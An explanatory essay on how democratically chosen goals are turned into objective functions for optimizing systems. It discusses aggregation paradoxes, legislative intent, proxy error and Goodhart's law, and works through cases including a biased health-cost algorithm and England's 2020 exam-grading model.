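# Translating democratically chosen goals into machine objective functions

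## From a voted goal to a function a machine maximizes

Democratic governments set goals in words. Voters approve a ballot measure, a legislature passes a statute or a minister announces a priority, and the stated goal is something like safer streets or housing for people in need. A computer system that allocates flats or police patrols uses a formula to score the possible decisions and returns the one with the highest score. Turning the words into a formula involves many choices, and these can change which family gets a particular flat.

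Such systems use *optimization*, which governments adopted long before machine learning. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum recount in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) that during the Second World War, mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union began to look for the best large-scale policies under limited budgets, from wood production to the allocation of air forces. Government agencies now run software that decides who qualifies for benefits, and police forces have used commercial programs that recommend where to patrol.

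Here, a *mandate* is a goal set in ordinary or legal language by a vote, a statute or an elected official. An *objective function* is the formula that gives each possible outcome a number, which the system tries to maximize. *Translation* covers all the choices that turn the mandate into the objective function, limits and rules a system runs on. The *translator* is whoever makes those choices, whether a legislator, an agency, a contractor, an AI laboratory or another model. *Discretion* is the range of choices the mandate leaves open to the translator.

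### The general form

Many optimizing systems fit one pattern:

choose x to maximize w₁·m₁(x) + w₂·m₂(x) + …, subject to limits on x

Here x is the decision, for example a list of the households that will get a flat. Each m measures how well that decision does on one goal. Few goals can be measured directly, so most of the m's are *proxies*, measurable quantities used in place of the goal, as a college might use grades in place of scholastic achievement. Each w is a *weight*, a number that sets how much one goal counts relative to the others. Only the ratios between weights matter, so doubling all of them doesn't change which decision wins. The limits are *constraints*, which the system must respect no matter how much breaking them would improve the objective.

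Some systems don't fit this pattern. Some public programs sort people by one criterion and use the next only to break ties. Developers train language models partly on people's judgments of answers, which no one could write down as a short list of m's. The pattern is still useful because it shows where the value judgments are.

Laufer and colleagues show that value judgments enter every part of the optimization problem. Choosing the decision variables, x, determines what is open to decision. A system that picks tenants for 100 flats cannot conclude that the town should have built 200, because it cannot vary the number of flats. Choosing the measures, the m's, leaves out whatever nobody measures. Results also depend on whether a value is treated as a term to maximize or as a limit. Their example is a city that wants transport for its residents. A private contractor maximizes profit, subject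 to a clause requiring a minimum level of service in poor neighbourhoods. A public agency maximizes access, subject to a budget. Both formulas include access and cost, but the contractor has no reason to run more buses than the clause requires. A constraint gives no reason to prefer one permitted decision to another, and solutions tend to end up right at the limit. Turning every value into an objective is no more reliable, since if safety were the only goal, the best car would be one that stays parked.

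Calling a decision "optimal" is therefore weaker praise than it sounds. Laufer and colleagues point out that any decision can be made optimal by choosing a narrow enough set of options and a suitable objective.

### One hundred flats

Suppose a town votes to rent out 100 subsidized flats "to those in greatest need, with regard to time waited, and fairly across districts". Far more than 100 households apply, and the housing office wants a computer to rank them.

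The applicants include a family of six who live in two rooms and applied a year ago, a man who sleeps in his car and applied last week, and a pensioner who has waited eight years and pays 60 percent of her income in rent. The family comes first if need means crowding, the man if it means having no home, and the pensioner if it means the burden of rent. Each is an honest reading of "greatest need", and the office has not yet dealt with waiting time or districts.

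Before the computer can rank anyone, the translator has to answer all of the following.

| Choice | Some possible answers | Did the voters settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| How many flats, and which considerations count | 100 flats; need, time waited, districts | Yes |
| What counts as need | Homelessness, crowding, rent burden, illness, danger at home | No |
| Which data | Applicants' own statements, tax records, a social worker's visit | No |
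| What scale | Need as yes or no, or as points from 0 to 10; waiting time with or without a ceiling | No |
| What weights | How many years of waiting make up for one step of need | In part: need seems to come ahead of waiting, but by no stated amount |
| What limits | A minimum for each district: equal, by population, or by number of applicants | Only that districts matter |
| What order | District rule first and general ranking second, or the reverse | No |
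| How ties break | Lottery, date of application, household size | No |

Even the order in which the office fills the flats, which looks like the most technical of these choices, can decide who gets a home. Suppose the town has five districts, and the office reserves 15 flats for each and leaves another 25 open to everyone. One district, Harbour, has exactly five applicants among the 25 highest scores in town, and its sixteenth-best applicant scores too low to win an open flat. If the office fills the open flats first, those five households take open flats, the next 15 from Harbour take the reserved ones, and Harbour gets 20. If the office fills the reserved flats first, the same five households take reserved flats, nobody else from Harbour scores high enough for an open one, and Harbour gets 15. The scores, weights and quotas are the same in both cases. (A constraint of "at least 15 per district"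 in the general formula, with the sum of the tenants' scores as the objective, also gives Harbour 15.) The phrase "fairly across districts" is compatible with either order, so the voters did not make the choice that decides whether five Harbour households get a home.

Real housing authorities faced the same gap before they had any algorithm. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report a study by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. The study examined the rules that American authorities wrote by hand for housing assistance. Those rules put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rent burdens, although helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic purpose. The officials may have intended this, but Johnson and Zhang found that they rarely gave reasons and that outsiders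 could hardly reconstruct them afterwards.

One argument for formulas is that officials have to name the quantity a predictive system should predict before they can train it. They can no longer leave their purpose vague, and the debate moves from the list of criteria to the choice of target. When officials have several purposes, they usually add them up in one composite target, much like the general formula above. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that such composites quickly become unwieldy and seldom get serious public debate, so people outside the office may not examine the weights even though the formula makes them explicit.

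### Citizens choose the ends

In one influential view of democracy, citizens choose the ends and people with the right knowledge find the means, which makes the division between voters and technicians look entirely proper. The philosopher Thomas Christiano developed this view in *The Rule of the Many* (1996) to answer a worry, as old as Plato, that good government needs a division of intellectual labour and that democracy is incompatible with one.

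In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, Christiano (2015) says he wanted a role for citizens that would keep them in control but leave them time for jobs, families and other things. His solution was that citizens determine the society's aims and the rest of the state faithfully pursues them as best it can. In a later essay on experts and citizens, which Ivanković (2015) quotes in *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, Christiano puts citizens "in the driver's seat" as long as they choose the basic aims. By these he means all the values a society holds for their own sake and the trade-offs between them. Most people choose among packages of aims that parties and civic groups have prepared, and politicians and experts then turn the chosen package into policy.

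Voters should choose the ends and experts should choose the means. Economics and law are full-time occupations, so most voters cannot master them, but nobody has a comparable claim to authority over ends. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, Christiano (2019) grants that some people think better about values than others, but holds that a society with many moral outlooks has no uncontroversial way to identify them. Giving some citizens a larger say over ends would therefore mean publicly favouring their interests.

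Christiano has parties, civil servants and scientists in mind, but his view that voters should choose the aims and leave the means to others is also attractive for software, especially software whose workings nobody can follow. He points out that people routinely rely on doctors and mechanics without understanding the reasons for their advice, and mostly get what they wanted. If that is acceptable, voters don't need to understand how a model reaches its ranking, provided they chose what the ranking is for. Opacity would then be a defect only in the means, which voters were never responsible for choosing.

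The proviso is demanding, however, because Christiano requires that the aims be determinate enough to guide policy and that citizens themselves settle how to trade one aim against another. The flats vote meets neither requirement. The town chose three aims without defining any of them precisely or deciding how to weigh need against years of waiting. By Christiano's standard, the town has not finished choosing its aims, and whoever writes the formula will make the remaining choices for it.

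Critics doubt that citizens could fully specify a goal even if they tried. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Values-Only Voting?* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2017) that values and facts are hard to separate, because nobody can sensibly rank environmental protection against economic growth without knowing how much of one must be given up for the other. The town's voters have the same problem, since how much waiting time ought to count depends on who is in the queue and on how many desperate households arrived last month, which the voters did not know.

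Brennan's other objection is that voters can't judge how well a party has pursued the goals they chose. Christiano's citizens are like a yacht owner who names the destination and leaves the sailing to the captain. But the owner can see whether he has arrived in Bermuda or in Haiti. If voters elect a Full Employment Party and unemployment doubles, the party may have failed, or it may have done the best that anyone could in a terrible four years. Voters lack the social science needed to tell which.

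Christiano came to accept part of this. His early view was that democracy exists as long as the state pursues the aims citizens chose, whether or not they can tell. After criticism from the philosopher Snježana Prijić-Samaržija, he agreed that citizens also need a reasonable basis for confidence that the state is pursuing their aims, and some way to respond when that confidence breaks down. He thinks they can have this with little effort, because rival parties and interest groups watch one another, and experts in neighbouring fields understand enough of each other's work to spot bad science. If a party relies on seriously deficient research, someone will draw attention to it.

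That reply is reasonable for means but much weaker for translation. The alarm depends on experts who share standards, and Christiano argued that citizens should choose the aims because no such standards exist for aims. Statisticians will object if a housing office misuses statistics. But if the office defines need as rent burden when most voters had homelessness in mind, it has made no scientific error for an expert to report.

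### Whether the ends arrive intact

This arrangement assumes that the ends reach the machine in the form citizens chose. Public purchasing rules make the same assumption. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) examined two checklists for governments that buy AI systems, one from Canada and one from the World Economic Forum. The Forum's guidance advises officials to state the problem clearly and leave the specification of the solution to technology partners. This is Christiano's division of labour applied to procurement. Shen and colleagues note that engineers must first convert the problem statement into precise terms, and they call this step *objective design*.

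They illustrate this with a self-driving car whose goal is to drive safely. An engineer encodes that goal as always giving way to other traffic, so at a busy intersection the car never makes its turn. The engineer understood the goal and the software followed its instruction exactly; the fault lies in how the goal was translated into the instruction. The stuck car makes this error obvious, but a list of 100 tenants would look ordinary under any of the definitions of need above, and a rejected applicant has no easy way to learn which one the office used.

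There is no general test for catching such errors. Shen and colleagues list measuring whether a technical objective matches a policy goal as an open research problem, and they add that each further term in an objective makes the weighting harder to get right. Sometimes there is no settled goal to match. For example, criminal justice agencies widely use AI systems without a clear account of how those systems define and measure crime. Shen and colleagues recommend involving the people affected while engineers write the objective, and documenting how the engineers wrote it. Both would help the town, since voters could at least object to a definition of need they could read.

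When a policy is vague and nobody asks for clarification, the programmer decides what it means. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe programmers who make their own judgment calls on ambiguous rules as "effectively usurping the authority to define policy". The programmer may simply need to enter a value before a deadline, without the ambition that "usurping" suggests.

Translation follows a rough order, and errors in one step carry over to the next. It starts with a goal, which a vote may not supply, because it can produce majorities that conflict with one another. Someone then decides what to measure, someone sets the weights, and programmers turn the legal text into rules a computer can run. Developers of language models can instead gather *principles*, written sentences such as "avoid harm", sometimes from members of the public. *Annotators*, who may be people or other models, use those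 principles to judge which of two answers is better. In both cases, agencies, contractors and laboratories do the work. How they divide it affects whether the interpreter of a mandate has become its real author, and what voters, courts or auditors could do about it.

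## Whether a vote supplies one goal to translate

A translator can only get the voters' goal right if they have one. Imagine a region where three equal blocs of voters vote separately on three goals: shorter hospital waiting times, no tax rise and no cuts to other services. The region cannot have all three, because shorter waits cost money that must come from taxes or other services. Every voter knows this, and each bloc rejects a different goal and accepts the other two.

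| | Shorter waits | No tax rise | No cuts to other services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bloc B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bloc C | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Passes 2 to 1 | Passes 2 to 1 | Passes 2 to 1 |

Each bloc has a workable budget in mind. A would cut other services, B would raise taxes, and C would leave the waits as they are. The region as a whole has adopted an impossible budget, although nobody voted carelessly.

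The machine's output depends on how the programmer enters these goals. The optimizer finds no solution if she enters them as three constraints, but always returns a budget if she enters them as three weighted terms. Suppose the promised reduction in waits costs 90 million a year, and the formula deducts a penalty for new taxes, for cuts and for any shortfall in hospital funding. If each penalty is proportional to the amount, the whole 90 million falls on the goal with the lowest weight, even if that weight is only one percent below the others. If the penalties grow with the square of the amount and the weights are equal, 30 million falls on each goal. Taxes then rise, services shrink and waits fall by less than promised, a budget no bloc proposed. Whatever the penalties, the result overrides at least one goal that two thirds of the voters supported.

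### Changing the voting rule

Majority voting is not the only rule with this problem. The philosophers List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, studied how a group can turn its members' yes-or-no judgments on connected questions into a single set of judgments. They asked for a rule that meets three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of individual views, as long as each person's own views are rational.
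- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which views.
- Systematicity: the collective judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The group's judgments must also be complete (the group accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all these conditions. The theorem holds for any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim.

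The three blocs show how the proof works. Let P be "shorter waits" and Q be "no tax rise". Given the region's finances, P and Q together mean cutting other services, so "no cuts" amounts to "not both P and Q". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, and all three propositions have the same number. The rule must therefore accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the first two imply "both P and Q", which contradicts the third. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "both P and Q", the opposite of the third. That implies P, which the rule has rejected. A simple majority threshold leads to the first contradiction, and a three-quarters threshold leads to the second.

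List and Pettit examine what groups give up to reach decisions. One solution is for opinions to converge. This works if an odd number of voters can stand in a line so that, for each proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents are on the other. Majority voting then reproduces the views of the person in the middle, which are coherent. The three blocs cannot form such a line, because whichever bloc stands in the middle, the goal it rejects has supporters on both sides.

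A group can instead vote on some propositions first and deduce the rest. If the region votes first on waits and taxes, it must cut services. If it votes first on taxes and services, the waits stay, and if it votes first on waits and services, taxes go up. The votes give no reason to prefer one order over another. List and Pettit describe a political party that drifts into such a sequence. In January it promises lower taxes, in June it promises more defence spending, and by September those promises limit what it can decide about the rest of the budget.

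Deciding by separate votes on each condition can even produce a result that everyone opposes. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition passes by two votes to one, so if the decision is deduced from those votes, the workers lose the pay rise. A scoring formula assembled from separately approved criteria carries the same risk.

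Groups can also require more than a majority. List's result guarantees consistency among three propositions if each needs more than two thirds of the vote. The region's goals have exactly two thirds each, so it would adopt none of them. The remaining practical option is to give someone authority to decide, perhaps only when majorities conflict and subject to appeal. List and Pettit see company directors in this role. The programmer who sets the penalties in the region's formula has the same power, though nobody may have appointed her to use it and there may be no way to appeal.

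The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every possible pattern of opinion, but it doesn't show how often real opinions conflict like this. Systematicity is the easiest condition to doubt, and List and Pettit call it demanding. But a group that drops it has to decide which propositions come first, which is one of the choices the region's voters never made.

### The intention of a legislature

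A legislature may be no better placed than an electorate to supply a single goal, even though its members debate and then adopt one text. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'" (1992) that this process does not give them a single intention. *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (Doerfler 2017) sets out Shepsle's two main arguments.

One is that majority preferences can run in a circle. Suppose the three blocs sit in a parliament and rank three budgets:

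| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Cut services | Raise taxes | Keep the waits |
| Bloc B | Raise taxes | Keep the waits | Cut services |
| Bloc C | Keep the waits | Cut services | Raise taxes |

Majorities prefer cutting services to raising taxes, raising taxes to keeping current waiting times, and keeping current waiting times to cutting services. If the chamber votes on two budgets and then puts the winner against the third, the budget the chair saves for last always wins. Shepsle concluded that nobody can separate the will of the majority from the manoeuvres of whoever sets the agenda.

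His other argument is that legislators can vote the same way for different reasons. One may vote for a health program because she expects it to work, and another because he expects it to fail and wants something to show his voters. An engineer who asked them what the program should maximize would get incompatible answers. Doubts that a legislature has a single intention are common among lawyers. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, describes schools of interpretation that otherwise disagree but share the premise that Congress has no subjective intention on the hard questions that reach court.

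Doerfler also reports several replies. The legal scholars Daniel Farber and Philip Frickey held that the predicted instability does not match what is known about Congress, though others answer that legislative procedure can hide the cycles. Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out that people readily attribute intentions to companies and armies. The linguist Timothy Grinsell observed that one person's rankings can also cycle when she applies a word with several criteria, such as "healthy", and nobody concludes that she has no intentions. Grinsell's reply defends legislatures, but it doesn't solve the translator's problem. "Need" also has several criteria, so even a single minister may have no consistent ranking to translate.

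The legal scholar Richard Ekins argues in *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012) that a legislature can act on one shared plan. Philosophical work on shared action helps explain how this could work. In Doerfler's example, two strangers who happen to walk side by side through a park are not walking together, while a couple on a date are, because each intends that *they* take the walk. People can share an intention without all having thought about its details, as when one person leaves the destination of a trip to the other. Following Lawrence Solan, Doerfler suggests that legislators might likewise enact a policy and leave its details to a committee, a member or an outsider. In principle, then, a legislature could intend a formula that most of its members had never seen.

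Doerfler accepts this philosophy but denies that it describes Congress. A company's lawyer can settle a case in the company's name because the company's members have agreed to leave legal strategy to her. Members of Congress haven't agreed to leave a bill's meaning to its sponsors, and they don't read the text closely enough to form intentions about particular provisions. They share an intention to enact the words if enough of them vote yes, plus a few commitments in procedural rules, definitions and preambles. He recommends that judges read a statute as if it had a single author, while recognizing that this author is fictional. Victoria Nourse, also a law professor, is less sceptical. In *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* she rejects "cheap intent skepticism" because groups like Congress do make decisions, and evidence from the legislative context can show what those decisions mean.

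Ekins and Nourse may well be right that legislators can decide something together, but a shared plan guides the translator only on what it covers. If legislators intended an agency to settle the weights, the agency has permission to choose them but no guidance on which to choose.

### Mandates from elections

Elected officials may claim that voters chose the goals in their programmes. Dahl (1988), in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency*, breaks this claim into four steps. The first is that an election gives the winner legal authority. The second is that it shows which candidate most voters, or at least the largest group of them, preferred. The third is that it shows that a majority wants the winner's policies, and the fourth is that those policies should therefore prevail when Congress disagrees. Dahl accepts the first two steps but argues that the third may be false, in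 which case the fourth fails as well.

A ballot records a choice of candidate but not the reason for it. Dahl relies on Stanley Kelley's analysis of surveys from the 1964 and 1972 landslides. Large majorities of the people who cared about the issues supported some of the winners' major policies, but no more than 21 percent of respondents gave any one of those policies as a reason to like Johnson, Nixon or their parties. In 1980, Ronald Reagan's running mate announced a mandate for peace, prosperity and much else. Reagan had won 50.9 percent of the vote, and many of his voters mainly wanted Jimmy Carter out of office.

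Kelley thought that surveys could in principle establish a mandate where election results could not. Dahl agreed that this might be possible, but noted that politicians announce mandates long before anyone has done the analysis. Kelley's own book on the elections of 1964, 1972 and 1980, for example, did not appear until 1983. In *Presidential Mandates* (2001), Conley examined elections since 1828 and found that presidents claim mandates only when they can mobilize voters and members of Congress behind a major change. Such claims are therefore evidence of political strength, but not evidence that voters endorsed the policy.

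Dahl's doubts apply most strongly to votes for candidates. In a ballot measure, people do vote on a policy, although three measures can still conflict, as they did in the region. Dahl's positive conclusion is more useful for translation. He holds that an election gives the winner the authority and opportunity to try to get policies adopted by constitutional means. A minister can therefore give an agency a goal, but cannot settle an argument about the formula by saying that voters chose it.

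### Vague words in a complete formula

Legislators who can't agree on a goal can often agree on wording. The three blocs might unanimously pass a law promising "timely care within a responsible budget", each expecting its own budget to follow. If they insisted on precision, they would pass no law. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls agreements like this *incompletely theorized*. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), he describes people who accept an abstract formulation, such as equality under the law, while disagreeing sharply about larger questions, and he considers such agreements crucial to making constitutions.

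In his earlier *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) instead emphasizes agreement on particulars, where people agree on the outcome of a case, and on a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. He thinks such agreements promote stability and let people who differ deeply show each other respect.

An objective function makes both kinds of agreement hard to preserve. A judge can wait for a dispute and decide only what it requires, but the function assigns a value to every option the system considers, including options no legislator discussed. If the text doesn't mention a consideration and the programmer leaves it out, its weight is zero, which is as definite a choice as any other number. When people agree on particular cases, many formulas can reproduce the agreed results but give different results in the next case, so someone has to pick one. Designers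 can make a system refer gaps to people, but they first have to decide what counts as a gap.

### A tax system with an agreed aim

Consensus on the aim would end the dispute between the blocs. In *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, Mökander and Schroeder (2024) imagine a country that broadly agrees on reducing economic inequality, though they admit such agreement is highly unlikely. An AI system pursues this aim through taxation. It uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, observes how well they score and adjusts. The system tests tax policies on the population, observes how people respond and keeps revising the policy.

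Officials still have to choose the goal function, the parts of tax policy that the system may change, and the data it may use. They must decide whether equality concerns what people have or what they are able to do, and whether to count income, wealth or both. A system that only reduced inequality might make everyone equally poor, so Mökander and Schroeder suggest a safeguard, such as John Rawls's principle of maximizing the welfare of the worst-off. The imagined consensus on less inequality did not include such a safeguard. Anything outside the goal function and constraints would carry no weight, so personal freedom would count only if somebody wrote it in.

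Even a system that worked as intended might be unwelcome. Mökander and Schroeder argue that officials' inconsistent application of today's laws has softened the laws' effects. If a machine applied the same laws as efficiently as possible, people might find that they were uncomfortable with them. The system would also learn to shape taxpayers' attitudes, so their later votes on taxation would partly reflect its influence.

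Mökander and Schroeder nonetheless count explicit aims as the main democratic benefit of such a system, because citizens who cannot follow the technical details can still debate what kind of equality they want. Their argument is a thought experiment, with no trial or survey of taxpayers, so the discomfort is a prediction. Sunstein's account makes that prediction plausible, since people who agreed only on a word may stop agreeing once they see the objective function. The debate Mökander and Schroeder hope for is less certain, because Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that composite targets are seldom debated.

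### One goal, several goals or none

What counts as a faithful translation depends on how much the voters agreed on. Sometimes they share one goal but express it badly. If a law calls for shorter hospital queues and the software shortens them by turning patients away, nearly everyone who supported the law will call that a mistake. In such cases a translation can be clearly right or wrong, and asking the voters or legislators what they meant would usually show which it is.

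People sometimes accept several goals without ranking them, as in the vote on the 100 flats. The mandate excludes some formulas, such as one that ignores need altogether, but is compatible with many sets of weights. A legislature can complete the goal by stating its priorities. If it doesn't, the translator has to choose the weights, and an honest account of the system would present them as an addition to the mandate.

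The three blocs have no agreed goal, so no formula can represent one faithfully. Any budget for the region overrides a majority, and the law on "timely care" would hide that conflict without resolving it. The programmer who writes a formula makes the decision the legislators avoided, and the relevant question is whether she had the authority to make it.

The translator often can't tell from a mandate's wording which situation they are in. Officials could learn more by showing people the results of several formulas before adopting one. If almost everyone rejects the same result, someone probably expressed a shared goal badly. If people accept all the aims but disagree about how much each should count, they need a ranking. This method can expose a deeper conflict but cannot resolve it, because the three blocs could answer every question clearly and still want incompatible budgets.

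## Choosing what to measure

The housing office with 100 flats to fill has to build its proxy for need from things it can observe, such as rents, incomes, rooms and the number of people who sleep in them.

### A proxy and its error

For each household, the relation between the proxy and the goal is:

proxy score = true need + error

The error is the difference between the office's score and the score it would give if it could measure need perfectly. Laufer and colleagues note that every measurement has some error, and that designers can either ignore it or model the uncertainty explicitly. If errors cancel out on average, the office can safely ignore them when estimating the town's average need, but not when identifying the neediest.

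Suppose 1,000 households apply for 100 flats. True need is 6 points for 100 of them and 4 points for the other 900. The office scores half of each group correctly, a quarter 3 points too low and a quarter 3 points too high, so the average error is zero.

| True need | Score 3 points too low | Correct score | Score 3 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25 households score 3 | 50 households score 6 | 25 households score 9 |
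| 4 | 225 households score 1 | 450 households score 4 | 225 households score 7 |

The office gives flats to the households with the highest scores. The 25 households that score 9 each get one, and a lottery among the 225 that score 7 decides the other 75. All 100 new tenants have scores that are 3 points too high. Only 25 of the 100 neediest households get a flat, and 50 of the others miss out even though the office measured them correctly, because their accurate score of 6 is lower than the inflated scores of 7. The new tenants' average score is 7.5, so the office may think it chose well, but their average true need is 4.5, barely above the 4.2 average for all applicants.

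A household can reach the top through high need, a favourable error or both, so choosing high scores also chooses large errors. The effect weakens as selection becomes less strict. With 300 flats, the tenants' average error would fall to 2.5 points and 75 of the neediest households would get flats. Software that searches a huge number of options for the single highest score selects very strictly.

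Nobody in the example cheated, but once applicants know that crowding counts, some can raise their score by registering a relative at their address, even though their need hasn't changed. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed in his work on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *Goodhart's law* is now better known in a shorter version: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. People apply the name both to changed behaviour and to the selection of errors in the example above.

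English schools provide a likely case. In *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, England's school exam regulator, Ofqual (2020), reports a comparison between teachers' estimates and the actual results of 332,300 students in GCSE English, an exam taken at about 16. In 2011 teachers estimated that 20.9 percent of students would get grade A or above, and 17.6 percent did. The gap was much wider at grade C, where teachers estimated 77.2 percent and 65.2 percent achieved it. A grade C mattered a great deal to students, and the authorities judged schools by it. Ofqual names these stakes as a probable cause, but adds that unusually many students were close to that grade, which would also widen the gap.

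A proxy can also be wrong before anyone optimizes it. If the office measures need by rent burden, a man who sleeps in his car scores zero because he pays no rent, and measuring rents more carefully won't help him. Comparing scores with social workers' assessments of a random sample of applicants would expose this mistake before the office allocated any flats. The same check could miss a proxy that fails under optimization. Such a proxy may track need well among applicants in general but badly among those with the highest scores, or it may stop tracking need once applicants learn the formula. The office has to keep checking the households it selects after the system is running to catch these failures.

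### Available data

People often measure what they already have data on. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, call this a *target of convenience*. Their example is using arrests to measure crime. Police miss many crimes, and they choose whom to arrest for those they observe. Even perfect crime records might be the wrong target, since a force that predicts crime accurately may make more arrests without preventing any crime.

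Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed one such choice from the inside. One of them spent six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American internet company and conducted more than 50 interviews. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. CarCorp's project manager asked the data scientists to "improve the quality" of these leads. The definition of quality then changed step by step:

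1. The business team agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, and took this to mean someone the dealer could finance.
2. Dealers had different approval rules, so the task became predicting which dealer would finance which person.
3. Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the data scientists declared this prediction impossible.
4. Credit scores strongly influence dealers, so the team turned to predicting those. CarCorp had them for about 10 percent of its leads, and only as ranges such as 476–525.
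5. Market research and word of mouth suggested that approval became much likelier above 500. A good lead became a person with a score over 500.

The last step also saved work, because most of the inconsistent ranges now fell entirely above or below 500. But many people were in ranges that straddled 500, and the best models for separating them did little better than chance. The company eventually halted the project. When a business analyst explained the failure, he cited the difficulty of telling low credit scores apart and no longer mentioned the difficulty of defining a good lead.

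The two main versions would have treated borrowers differently. Matching people to dealers would have given nearly everyone some chance of an offer, while the cut-off at 500 could have excluded everyone below it, including people dealers had been willing to finance. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was better, because it would have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, and the cut-off might have led dealers to consider people they usually passed over. The staff discussed what data they had, what more data would cost and whether the model worked, but they never debated this choice in ethical terms.

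CarCorp was a private company. Passi and Barocas chose the case because it showed the process especially clearly, though they saw similar dynamics in other projects there. A public agency has more reason to keep to its original goal, but it may be just as short of data. The town's housing office, for example, probably has complete records of rent but almost none of danger at home.

### Health costs and health needs

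The best-known measurement of the effects of choosing a convenient target is a 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and colleagues. They examined a commercial algorithm that helped an American health system choose patients for a program of extra care. The program was for people with complex health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's future costs. Cost was a convenient target because sicker patients generally cost more and insurance records contain costs for everyone.

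Black patients received less care than equally sick white patients, so their care cost less and the algorithm gave them lower scores. They made up 17.7 percent of the patients it marked for automatic enrolment. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would have been 46.5 percent if equally sick patients had equal access to care.

The researchers then trained new models on the same patients and changed only the *label*, the quantity the model learns to predict. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The developer worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84 percent in tests.

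Ordinary accuracy tests could not have revealed the problem, because the algorithm might predict costs equally well for both groups. Passi and Barocas note that developers usually test a model on data labelled the same way as its training data. Such a test measures how well the model predicts the label, but not whether the label matches the goal.

This was a commercial product, and no electorate or legislature had chosen its goal. The study shows how much the choice of label can matter, but not that anyone distorted a democratic mandate. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also question the usual account that the developers meant to measure need and picked a bad proxy. The health system may have wanted to cut costs, in which case the problem was its purpose, not the choice of cost as the target. With a public program, critics could at least compare the target with an official statement of the goal.

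### England's exam grades in 2020

England had such a statement in 2020, after the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. The cancelled exams included A levels, which students take at about 18 and universities use to select applicants. On 31 March, Gavin Williamson, the minister responsible, sent instructions to the head of Ofqual in *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier* (Williamson, 2020). He wanted students to receive calculated grades based on their schools' judgements, supplemented by other evidence. He also told Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that standards were maintained and that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years".

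These two requests conflicted because schools' judgements, taken together, were higher than a normal year's results. Ofqual found that using teachers' grades would have raised the share of A-level entries at the top grade, A*, from 7.7 to 13.9 percent, and the share at B or above from 51.1 to 65 percent. Almost all the teachers it interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day.

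In everyday language, maintaining a standard means that an A requires work as good as it did last year. In normal years, exam boards check this in two ways. They predict the year group's results from its earlier exams, on the principle that similar students should get similar grades, and senior examiners read samples of the students' work. In 2020 there were no scripts to read, so only the statistical prediction was left. Williamson was partly responsible for this substitution, since he had mentioned the distribution of grades in the same sentence as standards. But Ofqual's model also made each school's grades follow its own past results, which he had not asked for.

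Ofqual adjusted grades school by school because lowering everyone's grades to fix the national totals would have put students with strict teachers at a disadvantage to those with generous ones. Research also suggested that teachers judge the order of their students better than their exact grades. About half of teachers' estimates are right, a third are too high and a sixth too low, but the correlation between estimates and results is between 0.76 and 0.85. Ofqual therefore asked schools to rank their students in each subject as well as to propose grades. In its public consultation, 89 percent of respondents supported its general aims, but only 54 percent supported giving more weight to statistical expectations than to teachers' grades.

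For each school, subject and grade, the model calculated:

P = c + r × (q − p)

Here P is the predicted share of this year's students at that grade or better, and c is the share who achieved it at the same school in recent years. The term q − p adjusts for changes in intake. q is the share that national patterns would predict for this year's students from their earlier exams, and p is the same prediction for the school's previous students. The factor r reduces the adjustment when earlier exam results are missing for some students.

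In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7 percent of a school's past students got a B or better. The national pattern predicted 43.7 percent for this year's group and 38.3 percent for the earlier ones, a difference of 5.4 points. With r at 0.89, the result was 42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4, or 47.5 percent. Seventeen of the school's 35 students was the closest possible match to that share, so the student whom teachers ranked seventeenth got a B and the eighteenth got a C, whatever grades the teachers had proposed. Exam boards then shifted the grade boundaries slightly so that national results matched national predictions.

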